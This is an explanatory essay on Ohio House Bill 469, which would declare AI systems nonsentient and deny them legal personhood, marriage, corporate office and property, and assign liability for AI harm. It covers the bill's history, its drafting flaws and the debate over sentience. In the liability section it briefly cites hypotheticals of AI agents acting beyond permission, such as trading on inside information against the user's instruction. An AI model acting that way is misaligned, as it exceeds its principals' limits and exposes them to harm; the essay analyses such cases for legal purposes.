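# Thaddeus Claggett's case for declaring AI nonsentient in Ohio law

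## The bill, its sponsor and the record of his statements

House Bill 469 (HB 469) is a proposed Ohio law that would declare artificial intelligence systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood, the standing to hold rights and duties in law. State representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced it in September 2025, during the 2025–2026 term of the Ohio legislature, the 136th General Assembly. Most of the text concerns who is responsible for harm an AI system causes, though press coverage focused on a clause barring marriage between a human and an AI. In early December 2026 the bill was still in its first committee.

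Claggett, a Republican from Licking County, east of Columbus, is the bill's only sponsor. He also chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, as Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban* mentions. The House sent HB 469 to that committee, whose chair largely decides which of its bills get a hearing and a vote. Claggett therefore did not have to persuade another chair to take up the bill, and a hostile chair cannot explain its slow progress since then.

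### What the bill provides

HB 469 would add Chapter 1357 to the Ohio Revised Code, the state's collected statutes. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* first defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, that produces outputs by data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic or other computational methods. The definition applies whatever a system is called, so it covers both generative AI and any future superintelligence.

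The phrase about rules-based logic is very broad, since a great deal of ordinary software follows rules. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that Cory Scott, who heads the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University, told legislators that the phrase would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. TechNet, a trade group that includes several leading AI firms, made much the same complaint. Claggett accepted the point at least in part, telling Evans that he planned "to tighten up that language on what we mean, what we don't mean".

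The bill declares AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state", whatever any other Ohio law may provide. Under the next subsection, they do not have the status of a person, and the law shall not consider them to have consciousness, self-awareness "or similar traits of living beings". The chapter defines six terms, but not sentience or consciousness. It defines "emergent properties" (roughly, behaviour that nobody programmed) but never uses the term again, as Strohacker (2025) notes in a footnote to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. Strohacker is an attorney at the Legislative Service Commission, which drafts and analyses bills for Ohio legislators.

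Three further sections then close off particular roles:

- **Marriage.** No AI system can be a spouse or domestic partner, or hold any similar status, whether with a human or with another AI. An attempt at such a union is void. The text attaches no fine or criminal offence to trying.
- **Company office.** No AI system can serve as an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and any such appointment is void too.
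- **Property.** No AI system can own or control property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever assets it generates or manages count as those of the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".

That last phrase can apply to one firm that builds a model, a second that deploys it in a product and a third that runs the product day to day. The text gives no order of priority among them.

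The other seven of the bill's twelve sections deal with liability and safety. They make the owner or user responsible for harm, though developers and manufacturers can be held liable where a defect caused it. The AI system itself cannot be held liable, and a parent company can be only under certain conditions. Owners must supervise any system that could foreseeably affect human welfare, property or public safety. Owners, developers and manufacturers must all prioritize safety mechanisms. Calling a system "ethically trained" does not by itself excuse anyone. After a death, a serious injury or major property damage, the owners or developers must notify the authorities.

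### Personhood and sentience

The bill's title joins two ideas that are easy to confuse. Legal personhood is a status that the law confers. Sentience is the capacity to feel things such as pain or pleasure, which a being has or lacks regardless of the law.

Sentience is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. A corporation feels nothing, yet it can own a building, sign a lease and defend a lawsuit. HB 469 itself relies on this, since it defines "person" to include any entity that has legal personhood under Ohio law, except AI. A dog almost certainly feels pain but cannot own property. So even if AI systems are nonsentient, it does not follow that they cannot be persons, because the same argument would deny personhood to corporations. Nor would proof that a machine could suffer make it a person in an Ohio court.

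The bill does not explicitly link its declaration that AI is nonsentient, in subsection (A), to its denial of personhood, in subsection (B). Strohacker's official analysis does, introducing the bars on personhood, marriage, office and property with the words "As such". But each of those bars is a separate rule. If a legislator struck out the declaration and kept everything else, an AI system would still be unable to marry, sit on a board or hold title to a house, so the declaration needs its own justification.

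### Where the wording came from

Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* called HB 469 the latest of several state AI personhood measures that year. According to Wiley, in *New Ohio Bill Declares AI Can't Tie the Knot*, Claggett cited a 2024 Utah law and a Missouri proposal as models. Wiley's quotations from him do not match the wording in other outlets, so her account of his sources calls for some caution, but the bill texts support what she reports about Missouri.

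Utah's law, as Wiley describes it, bars AI from legal personhood, which matches one half of the Ohio bill's title. The Missouri proposal, HB 1462 of 2025, matches nearly all of the Ohio bill. Judging by the official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, it had the same declaration, followed by the same bars on personhood, marriage, company office and property in the same order, and it listed the same kinds of property. It also ruled out the same marketing labels ("aligned," "ethically trained," "value locked") as an excuse for harm. It is hard to believe that two drafters chose those three labels independently, so either Ohio borrowed from Missouri or both drew on a common template.

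The Ohio bill differs from Missouri's in only a few places, mostly in the liability sections. Missouri's version would have let a court hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary on any of three grounds. Ohio's keeps the same grounds but presumes that the parent company is not liable unless the person suing shows one of them. Missouri's summary also uses the phrase "As a result" to connect the declaration of nonsentience to the prohibitions, while the Ohio text has no connecting phrase.

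Missouri legislators returned to the idea in 2026. A House committee combined two bills into a substitute and approved it 10 to 0. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* records that nobody spoke against the original version at the hearing. The substitute kept the declaration of nonsentience and the prohibitions but reworked the rest. It dropped "owner" and "manufacturer" as defined terms, put most of the duties on developers and "deployers", and protected companies that follow a risk-management standard from punitive damages in negligence cases. It also defines "emergent properties", a term the Ohio bill defines but never uses.

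A Senate bill under the same name, SB 1012, met more resistance. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, testified against it before the House Emerging Issues Committee on 12 May. Much of the objection was to provisions that HB 469 does not contain, including rules for companion chatbots and a clause classing AI systems as products under product liability law, which covers harm from defective goods. It is unclear whether SB 1012 became law. But the Senate must have passed it before the House committee heard it, so by May it had already gone further than the Ohio bill has.

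### Progress in the Ohio House

The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Status* dates the introduction of HB 469 to 23 September 2025 and its referral to committee to 1 October. Some press accounts, including FindLaw's, give 25 September as the filing date.

Three hearings followed in little over three weeks, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page lists the witnesses. Claggett was the only witness on 21 October. On 4 November there were two supporters, Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI and John Crisp, who founded a small AI company in Toledo. Crisp told the committee that the bill was right to affirm that AI is not a person, according to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025). On 13 November David Edmonson of TechNet registered as the only opponent at any of the hearings. Scott and Stephanie Stock of Ohio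 Advocates for Medical Freedom registered that day as interested parties, meaning that they neither supported nor opposed the bill.

Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, found that the bill would have no direct effect on state or local budgets and thought it might make some lawsuits over AI easier for courts to decide.

HB 469 then stalled. As of 9 November 2026, the committee's page listed no fourth hearing and no amendments, although Claggett had told Evans a year earlier that amendments were coming. In early December, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Thaddeus J. Claggett Legislation* still listed the bill's current version as "As Introduced", so no substitute had replaced the original text and the committee had not reported the bill to the full House. The page lists the same status for all seven bills, including HB 469, that have Claggett as a primary sponsor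 this term.

Other legislators' AI bills had also stalled. Asked why in May 2026, House Speaker Matt Huffman said that members found it hard to see what they could usefully do, and worried that a state rule on AI would reach beyond Ohio and conflict with federal power over interstate commerce. His remarks, in WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*, were about AI bills in general, but they may explain more about HB 469 than anything in the bill's own file. A chair can bring a bill to a committee vote but cannot bring it to the floor alone.

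By November the legislature had entered its lame-duck period, the weeks between the election and the end of the term. Bryden (2026), in *Lame duck is an opportunity for legislators to act on data centers*, urged members to use that time. AI bills looked unlikely to pass. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that legislators of both parties were still trying to meet a December deadline, and Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, relayed a count of eight AI bills in Claggett's committee. Ohio bills do not carry over between General Assemblies, so if both chambers do not pass HB 469 before the term ends, Claggett or someone else would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

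### Where Claggett has explained himself

Claggett made most of his recorded statements on the subject in October and November 2025, when the bill was new. Some were recorded much more directly than others.

The source for what Claggett told the committee on 21 October is press coverage, chiefly Signal Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers discuss banning AI marriages*, which quotes him on human responsibility before the courts. Landymore's *Ohio Seeks to Ban Human-AI Marriage* relays part of an interview he gave the same month to NBC4, a Columbus television station, including his concern about computer systems that act more and more like humans. Another interview, with the news site Cleveland.com, is also reported second-hand. The Daily Dot's *Proposed Ohio law would block AI* names the outlet, and RedState's *New Ohio Bill Would Outlaw AI From Marrying Humans and Owning Property* (2025) carries some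 of the same remarks about marriage and legal loopholes.

The fullest account of Claggett's views is Evans's article in the Ohio Capital Journal, published on 17 November 2025. Evans spoke to Claggett after the third hearing and quotes him at length on the courts, marriage and the religious grounds for separating humans from machines. The article places the hearing on a Wednesday, but the official date was a Thursday. Other reports of his views can be checked against this article where they are thin or second-hand.

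Eight days later, State Affairs published *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025), in which Claggett objected to federal preemption, meaning proposals in Washington to stop states from regulating AI. He also predicted that many of the roughly 15 AI measures then before his committee would advance out of it. The article does not mention HB 469, so it shows his general outlook and bears only indirectly on his case for the bill.

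Claggett returned to HB 469 in the Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026), published on 12 February. His list of things an AI could not be under Ohio law included "employees, or employers", but no section of the bill mentions employment. He may have meant that the bar follows from the general denial of personhood. That is plausible for employers, who have to be able to make contracts, but the bill leaves the question to a court.

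## Keeping a human answerable for harm done by AI

Claggett's main argument for HB 469 is that humans should be liable in court for harm done by AI. At the first hearing, in October 2025, he said, "Humans are responsible, humans are liable before the court", as Signal Ohio reported. He has since repeated the line with small changes. He explained his reasoning most fully in his interview with Evans in November 2025.

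Claggett argues, in Evans's paraphrase, that Western law works by judging an individual's responsibility before a court. In his view, developers are now building systems that act like individuals, and the courts are unprepared for "the intrusion of fake systems that portray human activity". On this argument, a wrongdoer could blame the system. To prevent that, he wants the law to have courts find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

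His wording had barely changed by May 2026, when he told NPR, "It is the human responsible before the court". Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that Claggett also hopes enough states will pass such bills to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide.

Claggett's argument treats two ways of avoiding liability as one. If a legislature or court made an AI system a legal person, a company could tell its victims to sue the AI. A company could also accept that its AI has no legal standing and still plead that nobody chose or could have foreseen what the system did. Denying personhood stops a company from naming the AI as the defendant, but it doesn't stop the plea that nobody was at fault, which a defendant can also make about harm done by a dog or a storm. HB 469 depends on its liability clauses to address that plea.

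Those clauses do not always make a human liable, either. An "owner" under the bill can be a corporation, and for commercial AI it usually would be, so Claggett's "human" has to include companies. No section makes an executive or engineer personally liable simply for working at a company whose AI did harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a small Ohio brokerage licenses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, and lets it trade in customers' accounts. The agent makes trades that one customer never approved, and she loses $40,000. Sections 1357.05 to 1357.12 of the text published by the Ohio General Assembly are relevant to who pays her.

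Section 1357.08 voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable, so the brokerage cannot shift liability to the agent. The brokerage also cannot claim that its trading fees belong to the agent, because section 1357.05 attributes whatever an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Read literally, that clause would also attribute the customer's savings to the brokerage, since the agent managed them, but the drafter almost certainly did not intend this.

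Suppose that the brokerage misused the software, which the developer had sold for drafting research notes with a warning not to let it trade. Section 1357.06(A) places responsibility for harm on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether or not the use was proper. The brokerage deployed and used the agent, so it must pay for the harm. The customer could also rely on Section 1357.07, under which an owner who fails to supervise a system that could foreseeably affect people's property may be negligent. The developer owes nothing unless the customer can prove that the developer was negligent or that the design was defective.

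Even in this easy case, a court would have to decide whether the customer must prove carelessness. Section 1357.06(A) appears to impose strict liability, meaning that the owner pays whether or not it was careless. But the next section explains when poor supervision counts as negligence, which is odd if owners always pay. The court might also have to decide who the "user" was. If the customer had started the agent herself through the brokerage's app, the brokerage could argue that she had "employed the AI" and was responsible for her own loss. The text has no rule for dividing a loss between owner and user.

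Suppose instead that the agent bought ten times too many shares because of a defect in its code. The brokerage is still responsible under 1357.06(A), which makes no exception for defects. Section 1357.06(B) adds that the developer may be liable too, "consistent with principles of product liability". But Ohio's existing product liability statute, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.71*, limits "harm" to death, physical injury, serious emotional distress or physical damage to other property. It excludes economic loss, and this customer has lost only money. If a court read that limit into HB 469, she could not use 1357.06(B) against the developer. She would still have her claim against the brokerage, and perhaps an ordinary common-law claim, which the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.72* (2001) leaves open for economic loss outside product liability.

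Finally, suppose that the brokerage is a shell, a subsidiary with $5,000 in the bank and a rich parent company. The customer wins her case and cannot collect. To reach the parent, she must ask the court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the subsidiary's separate legal existence. Under section 1357.11, the parent owes her nothing by that route unless she shows one of three things:

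- The parent's side intentionally left the subsidiary short of money to avoid paying for damage.
- Somebody used the corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
- The parent directly controlled decisions about the AI's development, deployment or risks while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The $5,000 balance suggests the first, but she would have to prove intent, and most of the evidence would be in the parent's own files. Subsection (B) of the same section may help her because it stops companies from using liability exemptions elsewhere in Ohio law to evade responsibility for direct harm, but it is unclear how far it limits the parent's protection.

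She may also be able to sue the parent directly under 1357.06(A), without piercing the corporate veil. Section 1357.11 restricts only veil-piercing, and a parent that itself "controls" the agent or "exercises authority over" it meets the bill's definition of an owner. A parent that merely holds shares in the brokerage would be safe from that claim.

Part of Claggett's worry is sound. An AI system with legal personhood and no money would work much like a shell company, since the victim would win a judgment against something that could not pay. HB 469 forbids that arrangement, but it lets a parent company use a shell company the same way unless the victim can prove abuse. The bill did not create this way to avoid paying for harm, since ordinary company law also protects parent companies by default, but people can still use it today.

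The remaining sections matter less here. If the brokerage had advertised the agent as "aligned", that alone would not excuse the brokerage under section 1357.10. Section 1357.12 requires notifying the authorities of death, significant bodily harm or major property damage, and a trading loss does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

### Claggett's assurance to software companies

Claggett told Evans that if a company's software is correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software". Section 1357.06(B) gives developers nearly the same protection. It does not hold them liable for misuse by a user or owner without proof of negligence or a design defect.

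The bill's definition of "owner" creates a difficulty because it includes anyone who "creates" an AI system. That makes every developer an owner too, and owners are responsible for harm even when it comes from misuse. On its face, the bill holds a company responsible as an owner while shielding it as a developer.

The words "who directed or employed the AI" may qualify "owner" as well as "user". If so, a developer that sold its software and then took no part in running it would fall outside 1357.06(A), and Claggett's assurance would be correct. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise the protection in 1357.06(B) would cover hardly any developers.

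It is less reassuring for a company that runs its model on its own servers, as the makers of the large chatbots do. Such a company creates, operates and controls the system, and arguably employs it to serve customers. If a user coaxes harmful instructions out of the chatbot, that is misuse, and Claggett's assurance ought to cover the company, but the text leaves room to argue that the company is not covered. Adding a sentence that makes 1357.06(A) subject to 1357.06(B) would probably solve this. Deleting "creates" from the definition would not, since "operates" would remain.

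Accounts of the bill differ on who would be responsible for harm. Signal Ohio reported that developers would be legally responsible, while Evans named "the user or the developer". The summary at the top of Strohacker's official analysis mentions users, but the detailed part uses "user or owner", as the bill does. Some of the confusion comes from the bill's definition of an owner, which includes developers. Still, a legislator who had read only Signal Ohio would think HB 469 was aimed at the makers of ChatGPT, while one who had read only Strohacker's summary would think it was aimed at their customers.

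### Whether the loophole exists

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill because he thinks its liability language closes "a dangerous loophole". Evans quotes him as worrying that a corporation could deploy an AI system that causes financial or physical harm and then disclaim responsibility for what its "AI agent" did. This is Claggett's argument applied to a company instead of a person. A court might not accept this defence.

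Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot on its website, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot had indicated that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but airline staff later said this was not allowed, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference.

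In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", calling this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

The case helps Claggett a little, since a large company did try to distance itself from its own chatbot. But "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of the company's argument. The tribunal rejected that argument under ordinary negligent misrepresentation law, without any statute on AI personhood. The ruling does not bind an Ohio court. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot only gave wrong information on the company's own site and took no action on anyone's behalf.

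American examples are harder to find. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried to argue that the system, not the company, caused the harm. In their reported remarks, neither Claggett nor his witnesses name a US case from 2025 or 2026 in which a defendant made that argument. The suit Kaste mentions, brought by families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada, is against OpenAI itself.

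Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. In a letter from the University of San Diego (2025), supporters described the bill as merely clarifying "what even the opposition agrees should be the law". They had a reason to make it sound uncontroversial, but if they were right, few people thought the defence was valid even before the law was passed.

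AB 316 achieves much of what Claggett wants in one operative sentence, without declaring anything about sentience or personhood. It is weaker than HB 469 in one respect, because it removes a defense but doesn't decide who pays. In California, the brokerage's customer would still have to prove her case against the brokerage, which could argue that nobody could have foreseen the trades. HB 469 makes that argument harder by naming the owner or user as responsible.

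John Crisp, the AI company founder who testified for HB 469, argued that every algorithm has a human author, deployer and beneficiary, and that those people must remain answerable, according to The Blade. He also asked for mandatory audit trails, so that when a deployer blames the AI there is evidence of "which human made which decision". He thought denying AI personhood would close the loophole only if such records were also kept. HB 469 does not require them. Under section 1357.09, regular evaluations or risk assessments "may be required", but the section does not specify who could require them.

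Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, sees a different "hole in the law." She told Kaste that AI agents will take actions nobody permitted, and that courts may have to separate what an AI did from what its user did, as they already do when employees break company rules and commit crimes. HB 469 instead holds the owner or user responsible even for actions nobody permitted. This is defensible for compensation, because the firm that profits from an agent is better placed than a stranger to supervise it and insure against its mistakes.

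Holding a human answerable is harder in criminal law, since most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Kaste imagines an AI agent that trades on inside information after its user has told it to stay within the law. The agent is not a legal person, and the user intended no crime. Claggett uses the language of guilt, such as transgression and "moral culpability", but the liability clauses of HB 469 draw on negligence and product liability and do not mention crimes.

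A Kentucky proposal does address crime. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Her rationale is the same as Claggett's, so support for the accountability argument is not limited to one party. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the concern as a person using AI to carry out a crime. That person already has a guilty mind, which makes the case much simpler than Forrest's example of an agent acting without permission.

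### Product liability and the definition of AI

TechNet, the trade group that opposed HB 469, argued that the bill's liability provisions posed "an existential risk" for developers and were unnecessary. It told the committee that product liability law already covers negligent or defective design, and that a separate scheme for AI would only add uncertainty and lawsuits. But Evans reports that Cory Scott, the Cleveland State University witness, said product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible personal property.

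The statute supports Scott. Under the Ohio Revised Code, a product must be an object, substance, mixture or raw material that "constitutes tangible personal property". A federal judge in Ohio applied those words to an app in July 2025, in *Deditch v. Uber Technologies, Inc*. Edward Deditch had sued Uber and Lyft after a driver who was switching between their apps hit his vehicle on a highway in 2019. He claimed that the companies had a duty to ensure that their apps did not cause distracted driving. The judge wrote that the statute's definition does not, on its face, cover a digital app, and Lyft conceded the point (Calabrese, 2025).

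Lyft nevertheless argued that the same statute had abolished Deditch's common-law claim. If so, a person injured by badly designed software in Ohio could have no design claim, because the statute would block the common-law claim without replacing it. Calabrese found no Ohio decision on the question for any kind of software and asked the state's Supreme Court to answer it. In January 2026 the justices voted 4 to 3 not to answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split Ohio High Court Won’t Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit* (2026).

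This gap is better documented than the one Claggett describes, and it doesn't depend on whether an AI system is a person. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, makes a similar point in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. He agrees that AI personhood would let makers dodge responsibility, but thinks the real confusion in some states is over whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the liability rules differ so much. HB 469 only partly settles this question for Ohio. It makes developers liable for defects in AI systems and ties that liability to product liability principles, but it doesn't state that software counts as a product, as Missouri's SB 1012 did.

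Scott warned that liability of that scope would be a "significant burden" for any software company and could be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish code for anyone to use and modify. Scott asked for an exemption for them. The bill as written is already hard for these developers to comply with. A volunteer who creates and releases a model is an owner, and section 1357.07 requires owners to supervise systems that could foreseeably cause harm, but the volunteer cannot supervise copies on strangers' computers. Scott also found the duty to prioritize safety too abstract, and would rather have companies disclose how they modelled risk during development.

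The bill's broad definition of AI, which TechNet and Scott both criticised, matters most in these clauses. Declaring a spellchecker nonsentient does little damage, but making somebody responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" from a GPS route or an automated loan decision is more serious. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* gives simple trading bots as another example and predicts that the cost would fall hardest on startups, which cannot afford large legal teams. The paper overstates its case by saying that the bill puts full responsibility on owners and users, since developers can be liable for defects. Its objection that negligence and consumer protection law already cover much of this harm is stronger, and the Air Canada ruling supports it.

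Claggett promised in reply to tighten the definition, which could exclude GPS and spellcheck from the bill. That would not settle when a chatbot's creator is responsible for a user's misuse, or whether a developer owes anything for a purely financial loss.

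## Declaring AI nonsentient before it becomes more capable

Claggett came closest to giving a reason for the declaration of nonsentience itself in his interview with Evans, where he described the bill as an attempt to define what is sentient and "what will forever and always be non-sentient". The bill does not define sentience, but it declares every present and future AI system nonsentient.

### The donkey and the image of God

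Claggett compared AI to a talking donkey. "It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak", he told Evans, because speech would not make the donkey human. This is sound as a point about evidence. Developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to sound human whether or not they feel anything.

But the comparison only shows that human-like behaviour doesn't prove a machine is human. Something else about the machine, such as how it works inside, might still matter. Someone could accept everything Claggett said about the donkey and still think that a future machine might qualify.

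To justify "forever and always", Claggett needs a reason why no machine could ever qualify, and only his religious argument gives one. Evans reports that Claggett sees a fundamental difference between human beings and a synthetic intelligence, however well developed, because of *imago dei*, the belief that God made humans in his own image. Most of the wording is Evans's paraphrase, so it is unclear how Claggett would spell out the argument. He seems to mean that God gave humans a standing that engineers cannot give a machine by improving it, which would make the difference permanent.

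This argument will persuade only people who share the belief, and they disagree about what the image of God consists of. Some theologians have identified it with reason, which makes a reasoning machine an awkward case. Others have identified it with a role that God assigned to humans, which no machine could acquire by becoming cleverer. HB 469 contains no religious language, so a legislator could vote for it on secular grounds, but would then need another reason to think the line is permanent.

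Even for believers, *imago dei* does not show that machines are nonsentient. In this tradition the image of God separates humans from animals, and animals feel. When Balaam's donkey speaks in the Book of Numbers, it first asks why he has beaten it three times. The story illustrates the gap in Claggett's argument, since the donkey can be hurt without being human.

Claggett conflated similar ideas in his interview with NBC4, where he said he wanted the law to stop computer systems "from ever being human in their agency", according to Landymore. Agency is the capacity to act on one's own choices, which animals such as donkeys also have to some degree.

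Claggett could fill the gap in his argument with a different premise, that only living things can feel. The bill hints at this premise when it denies AI the "traits of living beings". But the premise is a claim about biology, and neither the donkey nor *imago dei* supports it.

### Sentience or consciousness

Cory Scott, the Cleveland State University witness, recommended replacing "sentience" with "consciousness", Evans reports, because animals are sentient "but we would not consider them to be rational decision makers". Scott used "consciousness" to convey "autonomy, reflective thought, self-awareness". Philosophers usually use the word more broadly to mean having any experience at all, and in that sense a donkey is conscious too. His change would therefore help only if the bill also defined the word his way.

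Writing consciousness into subsection (A) would also be mostly redundant, because section 1357.02(B) of the Ohio General Assembly's text already denies AI consciousness.

A statute declaring that AI lacks autonomy or reflective thought might be easier to refute than one declaring that it cannot feel. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine feels pain, but AI agents already show autonomy in the plain sense of working for hours without instructions, and later systems may do more that looks like reflective thought. A statute denying these abilities would therefore probably become outdated sooner.

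Scott also made a more practical suggestion. He expected AI companies to advertise their tools' level of consciousness, and he pointed legislators to the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would make AI systems regularly disclose that they are not human. Scott thought this could help break "the illusion of consciousness" that long use of a chatbot can create. If Claggett's worry is that people will mistake a fluent machine for a person, disclosures would reach those people during the conversation, while few of them will read a declaration of nonsentience in the Ohio Revised Code.

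### Settling a question of fact by statute

Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosophy professor, answered Claggett in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, eight days after Evans's article appeared. Alexander and Simon (2025) agree with him about the donkey and think it unlikely that today's AI systems are conscious or sentient. But they object that whether something has feelings is a question of fact, which a legislature cannot decide by law. They point out that animals are not legal persons, and nobody has found it necessary to declare that they feel nothing.

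On this view, Ohio could deny AI personhood without declaring it nonsentient. Idaho and Utah have done roughly that. Fox News describes a 2022 Idaho measure that reserves legal personhood for human beings, and Utah's law puts AI in the same category as land, plants and bodies of water. Neither requires a finding about which things can feel. Alexander and Simon do not fully endorse Utah's version, though. They describe it as ruling out personhood "no matter how person-like" an AI becomes, which suggests they have doubts about any permanent ban.

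They contrast HB 469 with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law on when a person is legally dead. They say the Act has numerous scientific indicators that experts frequently update. In fact, the Act is only a few lines long and leaves the tests to "accepted medical standards". That arguably makes it a better example for them, since legislators defined the legal category and left doctors to determine who falls into it.

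They also worry, less convincingly, that a patient with an AI-driven brain implant or a veteran with a bionic limb might count as partly AI and lose the right to marry. The implant might well be an AI system under HB 469's broad definition, but the patient would remain a "natural person", and the bill takes no rights away from natural persons.

They also compare the bill to a law from the 1700s limiting all wheeled transport to 10 miles per hour forever. No Ohio legislature can bind a later one, so Claggett cannot make the declaration last "forever and always," and a later General Assembly could repeal it. Still, drivers would have demanded the repeal of the speed limit, whereas a sentient AI system could not vote or sue, so humans would have to notice the mistake and want to correct it.

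*Ohio House Bill 469*, an essay posted on an internet forum, grants that the bill has a sensible aim on liability but argues that nobody can objectively measure sentience, so Claggett cannot know that every possible machine lacks it. If he is wrong, a machine that suffers could not ask an Ohio court for relief. Drawing on work by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, the essay also warns that an intelligent entity with no legal recourse has no incentive to obey the law. But this warning is an objection to denying personhood, and it would apply equally if the bill left sentience out.

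Researchers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which makes it unlikely in current kinds of AI. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, by Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), proposes checking AI systems for features that scientific theories link to consciousness, since on some of those theories a computer could have them. Seth's view is much closer to Claggett's, but even he thinks consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

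### The case for a bright line

Claggett's best reply is that courts need certainty. He told Fox News that he wants "no question regarding the legal status of AI, no matter how sophisticated". If an AI system could instead gain rights whenever somebody proved that it was sentient, the case would depend on hired experts who disagreed about machine experience, and the company that built the system would hold most of the evidence. The company could also have trained the system to plead its case convincingly. In a survey by the marketing firm Fractl, which Fox News cites, 16% of respondents said they had already wondered whether an AI was sentient.

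The forum essay's point about measurement therefore helps Claggett in one respect. If nobody can measure sentience, legislators have a good reason not to make legal status depend on it. They often prefer a flat rule where individual judgments would be slow or easy to manipulate. The minimum voting age, for example, excludes even well-informed 17-year-olds.

The case for a bright line supports denying AI personhood, but it does not require declaring that AI feels nothing, just as setting a voting age does not require declaring that every 17-year-old lacks judgment. Claggett could get the certainty he wants from a provision that no evidence of sentience or consciousness entitles a court to treat an AI system as a person.

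A defender of the bill could answer that the declaration is only a legal fiction. The words "for all purposes under the laws of this state" support that reading, since they concern how Ohio law will treat AI, not whether AI is sentient. But a legal fiction should have some legal effect. The forum essay reports a search of Ohio's laws for "nonsentient entities", "consciousness" and "self-awareness" that found nothing relevant. If no Ohio rule depends on whether something is sentient, the declaration changes no result today. It would matter if a later legislature protected all sentient beings, but that legislature could decide whether to include AI.

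The essay's author suspects that the wording might be meant to prevent such a law, though it might equally reflect Claggett's personal beliefs. A simpler explanation is that it came from the Missouri bill, which had the same declaration first.

### Acting before AI outpaces the law

Claggett also argues that Ohio must act soon. He told Fox News that he wanted a legal framework in place "before these developments can outpace regulation". He told NBC4 that the technology was "moving so rapidly" that Ohio needed guardrails to keep a human in charge. He thinks the courts are "not yet set up" for such systems.

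This fits awkwardly with "forever and always". If no machine can ever be sentient, the declaration will be as true in 2040 as it is now, however capable machines become. But more people may come to believe that a machine is sentient, and Claggett's urgency makes most sense as a worry about that. Dalmar TV's *Ohio Lawmakers Weigh AI Regulations as Trump Executive Order Limits State Authority* reports that he thinks AI's ability to simulate human behaviour makes the legal distinction critical for preventing deception and keeping people accountable. He has a point about timing, because a legislature will find it harder to deny AI legal standing once many voters are attached to AI companions and companies rely on AI managers.

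Claggett also warned about crime. He told State Affairs in November 2025 that "AI is going to be used detrimentally against our people", and he wanted rules that would prepare the courts to deal with it. Declaring AI nonsentient does little about this real danger. Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice and asks his grandmother for money. A law that calls the voice generator nonsentient would not help her. Senate Bill 163, from the Republican senator Bill Blessing, would make it a felony to defraud someone with the help of AI, according to the Statehouse News Bureau. Claggett gave the warning while defending Ohio's right to regulate AI at all, and it supports that position much better than it supports HB 469.

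Critics think Claggett is moving too early, but for different reasons. The RedState commentator agrees that present-day AI is not sentient and calls the bill "a bit premature" because a program without self-awareness cannot freely agree to a contract anyway. Alexander and Simon think the facts are too uncertain to write into law. They want scientists, ethicists and legal scholars to help draft the legislation, and they want it to require periodic review.

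HB 469 has no review clause, but adding one would partly satisfy both sides. Claggett would get his rule now, and legislators would have to reconsider it as the technology changed.

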